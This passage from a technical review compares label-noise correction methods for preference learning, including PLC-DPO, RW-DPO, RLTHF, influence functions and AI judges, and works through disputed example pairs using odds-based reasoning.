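In ablations with the smaller Qwen model, the full method averaged 59.0% on four benchmarks. The average fell to 57.6% without the tie state, 51.6% without the flip state, and 48.9% without the warm-up and the confidence-based mixing. The flip state is therefore central to the gains, even on UltraFeedback without planted flips.

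### Planted flips and human disagreement

Cho and colleagues also flipped 5% to 30% of the labels at random. Compared with DPO trained on the original labels, PLC-DPO scored 62% to 71% on the Vicuna prompts across these flip rates, and ROPO scored 55% to 65%.

The flip weights contain information about which labels were reversed. With 20% of labels reversed, the average flip weight was 0.47 for reversed pairs and 0.20 for the others, and the AUROC was 0.73. But there were four times as many other pairs, so they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of those pairs may have been mislabeled before the reversal.

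In a second test, Cho and colleagues reversed labels in pairs they call hard, a term they don't define precisely. When these flips made up 5% of the dataset, the AUROC was 0.29, far worse than guessing. It rose to 0.37 at 10%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. When such flips were rare, the method tended to rate the reversed labels as more reliable than the intact ones. We would expect this if the model already ranked many of those pairs wrongly, because the reversed labels would then agree with the model's ranking.

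To test the effect of ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8 to 18.5 points. But when a model trained on the original data scored the pairs, the average tie weight was only slightly higher for the added ties (0.094) than for the other pairs (0.084).

The result on human disagreement is weaker. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous votes, 0.090 for pairs with divided votes and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties. The same table lists divided pairs as 1.6% below unanimous ones, which contradicts these averages. The differences between the averages are statistically significant but tiny. A pair with a tie weight of 0.09 is still trained almost entirely as clean or flipped, so PLC-DPO gives contested pairs such as the tea pair little protection.

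Correcting labels has another limit. When Cho and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF, every method eventually made the model worse, because the model already wrote better responses than those in the dataset. PLC-DPO only delayed the decline.

### RW-DPO

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The model's probability for the recorded label becomes

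w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

At w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At w = ½, the expression equals ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect. At w = 0, the label is fully reversed. The formula is the same as FA-DPO's, with w in place of 1 − ε, but RW-DPO learns w separately for each pair instead of predicting it from features.

The method alternates between updating the weights and training the model. It standardizes margins by dividing them by a robust estimate of their spread, without subtracting the average, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label. Every pair with a positive z keeps w = 1. For the others, let t = tanh(|z|/2), which rises from 0 toward 1 as the contradiction gets stronger. The new weight is

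w = k/(1 + k) × (1 + t)/(2t), or 1 if that is smaller

Here k measures how strongly the method resists lowering the weight further. It depends on the pair's previous weight and two settings, c and w_sat:

k = (e^c − 1) × (1 − log w_previous / log w_sat)

On the first update, only pairs with z below −c lose any weight. As a pair's weight falls, so does k, which allows the weight to fall further. If the weight reaches w_sat, k is zero and the next update sets w to 0. Whether this can happen depends on the settings. In the language-model experiments, c was 0.85 and w_sat was 0.005, so no weight could fall below 0.54. RW-DPO could therefore remove a pair's influence almost completely in those experiments, but it never reversed a pair.

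Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with other methods by training each for two epochs on the randomly reversed UltraFeedback labels described earlier. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows each method's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
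| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, which both judge individual pairs, beat clean-label DPO even with 30% of labels reversed. Their scores differ by no more than the variation across three training runs. The advantage took time to appear. After one epoch at that noise level, RW-DPO scored 31.6% and PLC-DPO 32.6%, compared with 26.4% for DPO.

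RW-DPO achieved this with a much smaller correction. Averaged over all pairs, it removed 3% to 5% of the weight on the recorded labels, while PLC-DPO put about 11% on the reversed labels. Depending on the flip rate, 26% to 51% of RW-DPO's correction fell on labels that had actually been flipped, while PLC-DPO's share was no higher than chance.

This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.73 that Cho and colleagues reported. But Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which may have fitted many of the reversed labels by then, whereas Cho and colleagues accumulated their weights during training. PLC-DPO still matched RW-DPO's win rate even though its final corrections were spread almost evenly over right and wrong labels, so a stable win rate doesn't show that a method found the errors.

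The models' rankings of held-out pairs support the same conclusion. With 30% of training labels reversed, ordinary DPO ranked 65.3% of clean test pairs correctly, RW-DPO 61.2% and PLC-DPO 61.0%. A method that mostly fixed wrong labels should raise this figure. Luo and colleagues note that ranking accuracy did not track the quality of generated text in their experiments, but we would also expect this drop if the methods had weakened or reversed many correct labels.

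### A hard pair in both methods

Suppose the wing pair has a margin of −0.8 after the warm-up. The average margin is 0.2, and both methods estimate a spread of 0.4. (Margins are usually small in these experiments because β is 0.01.) The label is correct, so ordinary DPO pushes the model in the right direction with a weight of 0.69.

In PLC-DPO, z is (−0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = −2.5. With equal starting weights, the flip state gets 99.9% of the weight and the confidence is almost 1, so the combined loss replaces 85% of the DPO loss. The remaining 15% of the DPO loss contributes +0.10 and the combined loss contributes −0.26. The net push is −0.16, toward the popular but wrong explanation.

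In RW-DPO, z is −0.8/0.4 = −2, and t is 0.76. With the language-model settings, the first update lowers w to 0.66, and w settles at 0.64 after repeated updates. The push stays in the right direction but falls to 0.13.

Luo and colleagues also simulated settings meant to recover flipped labels, with c = 1 and w_sat = 0.3. These settings reverse any pair whose z stays below −1.87. For the wing pair, w falls to 0.73 after one update and eventually to 0.

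| | Standardized margin | Verdict on the label | Push toward the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Trusted | +0.69 |
| PLC-DPO | −2.5 | 99.9% flipped | −0.16 |
| RW-DPO, language-model settings | −2 | w = 0.64 | +0.13 |
| RW-DPO, reversal settings | −2 | w = 0 | −0.31 |

If the multiplication pair had the same margin, it would get exactly the same numbers, and in its case the reversal would be correct. Neither method uses any other information that could distinguish the two pairs.

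Reversing a correct label also lowers the pair's margin further, which is the confirmation bias described earlier. Blocking gradients through the state weights prevents this within a single update but not from one update to the next. PLC-DPO limits the damage because the 15% of ordinary DPO still pushes the margin up. If z stays strongly negative, the two effects balance at a margin of about −1.7. A pair that starts below that rises to it, but the model still favors the wrong explanation.

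### Checks for self-confirmation

Cho and colleagues recognize this risk and report several checks. The first 20% of training contributes only 1.9% of the total correction weight. When they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, the AUROC for finding random flips barely changed (from 0.731 to 0.734), and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. So the results don't seem to depend on lucky or unlucky early verdicts.

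They also compared the flip weights with a separate reward model's preferences on 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The reward model disagreed with the label on 22.9% of the pairs, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.78. This shows that the labels flagged by the flip weights aren't peculiar to the model in training. But the reward model is the same Skywork model used to measure the win rates, and it may make the same errors as the trained model.

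None of these checks measures how often the method reverses correct labels on pairs that are hard for the model. Random flips can't show this, because they are unrelated to the model's errors. A longer warm-up helps only if more DPO training corrects those errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model and its frozen reference "share systematic errors".

Luo and colleagues come closer in simulations that concentrated reversed labels on comparisons with a high value of some feature unrelated to quality. With 10% of labels reversed, RW-DPO learned a preference direction 14 degrees from the true one, compared with 16 degrees for DPO. With 40% reversed, both were about 58 degrees off, and no other method did noticeably better. Reweighting therefore helped slightly when the bias was mild, but it can't recover once the bias has shaped the first fit strongly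 enough. These simulations used a simple linear model with no pretraining, so they can't show what happens when the misconception comes from the language model itself.

A more direct test would use pairs whose labels experts had confirmed but that ordinary DPO leaves with strongly negative margins. Researchers could reverse the labels of comparable pairs to create known errors, then train with PLC-DPO or RW-DPO and compare the weights the two groups receive. If the weights were similar, the method would be unable to distinguish correctly labeled pairs that the model gets wrong from mislabeled ones.

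## What outside evidence can settle a disputed pair?

On its own, a loss that corrects labels treats the multiplication pair, whose label favors a wrong product, the same way as the wing pair, whose label favors a correct explanation that the model ranks lower. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence that does not come from that model. Five kinds are available.

| Evidence | What it can settle | How it can fail |
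|---|---|---|
| A checkable answer, from a calculation, a test or a source | Mathematics, code, many facts | Correctness may not be the criterion, or both responses may be wrong |
| An expert | Specialized facts | Experts are scarce, and they differ on matters of judgment |
| A second annotator who gives reasons | Misreadings, differences in taste | Both annotators may believe the same misconception |
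| A differently trained AI judge | Clear errors in large numbers of pairs | It may have learned the same errors from similar text |
| A small trusted dataset | Biases that affect many labels | It may contain nothing relevant to the pair |

The formula for the probability p that a contradicted label is wrong is easier to extend to new evidence when written in odds, which are p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the label is wrong) / P(evidence if the label is right)

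If p is 37%, the odds that the label is wrong are 0.59. If an annotator with 80% accuracy independently contradicts the label, the odds rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and p rises to 70%. An annotator with 60% accuracy multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises p to 47%.

Checks help most when p is near one half. If a correct update scores +1 and a wrong one −1, as before, a perfect check adds an average of 1 point when p is 50% and 0.74 when p is 37%. It adds only 0.2 when p is 10% or 90%, because the developer would usually have made the right choice without it.

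### Targeted human labels

*RLTHF* uses a reward model to decide which pairs people should label. The procedure starts from unlabeled pairs:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs, which the developer sorts by reward gap.
3. The developer trusts labels with large positive gaps and reverses those with the most negative gaps. People label the pairs next to the reversed ones, where the reward model contradicts the label less strongly.
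4. A new reward model trains on the human-labeled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI-labeled pairs with higher gaps. The cycle then repeats.

To save effort, the researchers ran these steps on a random quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. The win rates in the table compare a model trained with DPO against its starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

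| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used, as a share of the full dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

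For HH-RLHF, 6% is about 9,700 labels. Using them on selected pairs worked much better than using them on random pairs, and also better than using human labels for every pair.

But the "human" labels in this experiment came from the original datasets, not from new annotators, and the researchers had already reversed every label that a reward model contradicted (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). Those reversals raised win rates, but they also made every "human" label match a reward model's ranking. The accuracy figures therefore show how well one reward model learned to reproduce another's rankings, and are weaker evidence of how well the method would work with real annotators.

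The researchers reversed the labels because human errors were "intertwined with the hard-to-annotate samples" that the method sends to people. Any targeted labeling has this problem, because ordinary annotators make the most mistakes on the pairs most worth checking. If annotators are 85% accurate overall but 65% accurate on the selected pairs, their disagreement with a label on one of these pairs multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by 1.9, not by 5.7. Selected pairs probably need experts, or annotators who explain their choices.

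In an ablation without the outside labels, five rounds of the procedure raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when the labels were included. When the researchers added the labels but neither repeated them nor filtered out doubtful AI labels, accuracy was 75.8%, so a few good labels can easily have little effect when mixed with many bad ones.

The automatic reversals in step 3 are risky for the wing pair. If the reward model scores the popular explanation far enough above the correct one, the method reverses the correct label without a person reviewing the pair.

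### Influence functions

A trusted dataset can also help to judge labels on pairs that nobody has rechecked. An influence function estimates how the loss on trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to reward models. For training pair i,

influence = −g_trustedᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

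Here g_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, g_trusted is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted pairs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive influence means the pair raises the loss on the trusted pairs, so its label is suspect.

If we ignore H, the formula compares the directions of g_i and g_trusted. Training on a pair moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction to g_i. If g_i and g_trusted point in similar directions, that move also lowers the trusted loss, and the influence is negative. Reversing a pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient and so changes the sign of its influence.

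Measuring influence against a trusted set can separate two pairs with the same loss. If the trusted set contains correct arithmetic, the multiplication pair should have a positive influence. If it also contains corrections of popular science misconceptions, the wing pair should have a negative influence, however strongly the model favors the wrong explanation. But if the trusted set contains nothing similar to a pair, the sign of that pair's influence may depend on incidental features such as length.

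Calculating H exactly is not feasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compressing the gradients took 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, but calculating the influences then took only 92 seconds.

To test detection, they reversed some labels in HH-RLHF to favor responses that were longer or more sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with the user). They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each altered dataset. The last row below is calculated from their results.

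| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Labels reversed | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Trusted pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC, influence functions | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| AUC, low confidence in the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Other labels flagged when catching 80% of the reversed ones | 34% | 51% |
| Share of those flags that were reversed labels | 14% | 6% |

Influence functions were clearly better at detecting reversed labels than the reward model's own confidence. They also caught more of them than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate, by about 5 percentage points for length bias and 15 for sycophancy. About 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect length bias nearly as well as the full set, and about 100 were enough for sycophancy. But catching most of the reversed labels meant flagging thousands of other pairs, some of which may already have been mislabeled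 in HH-RLHF.

The results also depend on how these "trusted" datasets are chosen. For length bias, Min and colleagues used ordinary HH-RLHF validation pairs, with no expert labeling, and kept those in which the chosen response was shorter. When they instead kept pairs in which the chosen response was longer, the AUC fell to 0.20, meaning the method usually ranked intact labels as more suspicious than reversed ones. With 145 trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with different kinds of prompts, the AUC was 0.62. Because the method finds labels that conflict with the trusted set, any bias in that set also biases the results.

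Min and colleagues then applied the method to HH-RLHF's original labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged pairs without seeing the labels.

| Pairs judged | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspicious, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, sycophancy | 33 | 59 | 8 |

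Excluding ties, being among the 100 most suspicious pairs multiplied the odds of a wrong label by about 6.6 in the length test and 2.7 in the sycophancy test. The score is therefore useful for choosing pairs to check, but reversing all 100 labels in the length test would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

In a further test on the dataset with added length bias, Min and colleagues reversed the most suspicious 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on validation pairs where people chose the shorter response, and fell from 45% to 38% where they chose the longer one. These figures provide little evidence about overall quality, because even a reward model trained on the original labels ranked only about 49% of the two groups combined correctly, no better than chance.

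### AI judges as second opinions

An AI judge is much cheaper than an expert and can be accurate on clear pairs. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested did well on RewardBench but less well on safety pairs. Accuracy can fall much further when nobody can check which answer is right.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The resulting benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

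The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with these labels on 60% of pairs. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%, based on results from those who had not taken part in the same discussion. The other models scored between about 41% and 59%, within the range that guessing could produce. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks at the time. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so the models' ranking is unreliable.

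A judge with 60% accuracy multiplies the odds of a label error by 1.5 at most. Fable 5 was right on only 31% of pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, as the two responses in a preference pair always do, compared with 69% of the other pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised Fable 5's accuracy on the same-prompt pairs to 47%. There were only 18 such pairs, and for most preference pairs a judge should consider how well a response answers the prompt. But the result shows that a judge can be consistently wrong because it applies a different criterion.

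The human labels were also hard to establish. The researchers' first judgments agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for judgments that they revised after discussion and marked as strongly confident, but only 49% across all revised judgments, so discussion alone wasn't enough. Averaging two researchers' original scores didn't help either. In 17% of disagreements, the discussion revealed that one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work.

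A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since the researchers had about 18 minutes for each set of three proposals before discussing them. It also applies to most preference labels, which annotators usually produce faster.

### Why a stronger model may add little on the hardest pairs

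A second model can be accurate on average and still judge disputed pairs poorly. Many of these pairs are disputed because the first model got them wrong, and a second model trained on similar text may get them wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and that two models are each 90% accurate. When the first model contradicts a label, the probability p that the label is wrong is 69%. The second model's verdict then changes p as follows.

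| Errors of the two models | Second model also contradicts the label | Second model supports the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 78% | 20% |

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.56 among judges from three companies. At that correlation, the second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, which reduces the effect of a second verdict against the label from a factor of 9 to about 1.6. If the second model instead supports the label, its verdict cancels the first at any correlation, because when two equally accurate models disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong. A developer should therefore take a second AI judge's disagreement with the first more seriously than its agreement.

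A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are likely to be on the hardest pairs, and accurate models tend to make the same errors. It may therefore be more useful to ask a strong model for something a person or program can check, such as a calculation, a passage from a source or a test that one response fails. The check then provides the evidence, so the model's verdict matters much less.

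### Decisions for three disputed pairs

Suppose a model contradicts the labels of the multiplication, wing and tea pairs, and the developer starts with an illustrative p of 37% for each.

| Pair | Evidence | p afterward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | A calculation | Over 99% | Reverse the label |
| Wing, no expert available | A second AI judge | 48% | Discard the pair |
| Wing, expert available | The same judge, then an expert | 5% | Keep the label, perhaps with more weight |
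| Tea | Annotators' reasons | Does not apply | Soften the label |

For the multiplication pair, the developer multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408, but the label marks 418 as the better answer. If the check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, for instance because someone swapped the two responses, it raises the odds that the label is wrong by a factor of 999. The developer should reverse the label and give the pair its normal weight. A short program could run the same check on every arithmetic pair in the dataset, including those where the model's prediction matches a wrong label.

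For the wing pair, the developer first asks another language model, which also favors the popular explanation. If the developer treated that answer as independent and 90% accurate, p would rise to 84% and the developer would reverse a correct label. If the developer allows for shared errors by using a factor of 1.6, p rises only to 48%. Neither keeping nor reversing the label would then help much, so without better evidence the developer should discard the pair, even though the misconception will remain.

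An expert in aerodynamics can provide stronger evidence. If the expert answers 95% of such questions correctly and supports the label, the odds that the label is wrong fall by a factor of 19, and p falls to 5%. The expert could also point to wind-tunnel footage in which smoke above the wing reaches the back edge first, which the developer can check without relying on anyone's authority. The label should stay, and extra weight is reasonable, though untested, because the pair corrects a real error. Adding several more verified pairs about airflow may be safer than greatly increasing this one's weight, since the model would have to fit the explanation in more than one wording.

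For the tea pair, the label favors the short answer, but a second annotator prefers the long one. If the developer assumed that one response must be better and that the second annotator was 80% accurate, p would rise to 70% and the label would look wrong. Asking both annotators for their reasons, as in the VariErr study, prevents this mistake. The first wanted a quick answer, the second wanted the extra tips, and both had read the responses correctly, so neither made an error and p does not apply. If five people split 3–2 for the short answer, the developer can use that split as a soft target.

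The developer should still check the prompt and the annotators' instructions before softening the label. If either calls for a brief answer, the short response is better by the stated criteria, and the label should keep its full weight.
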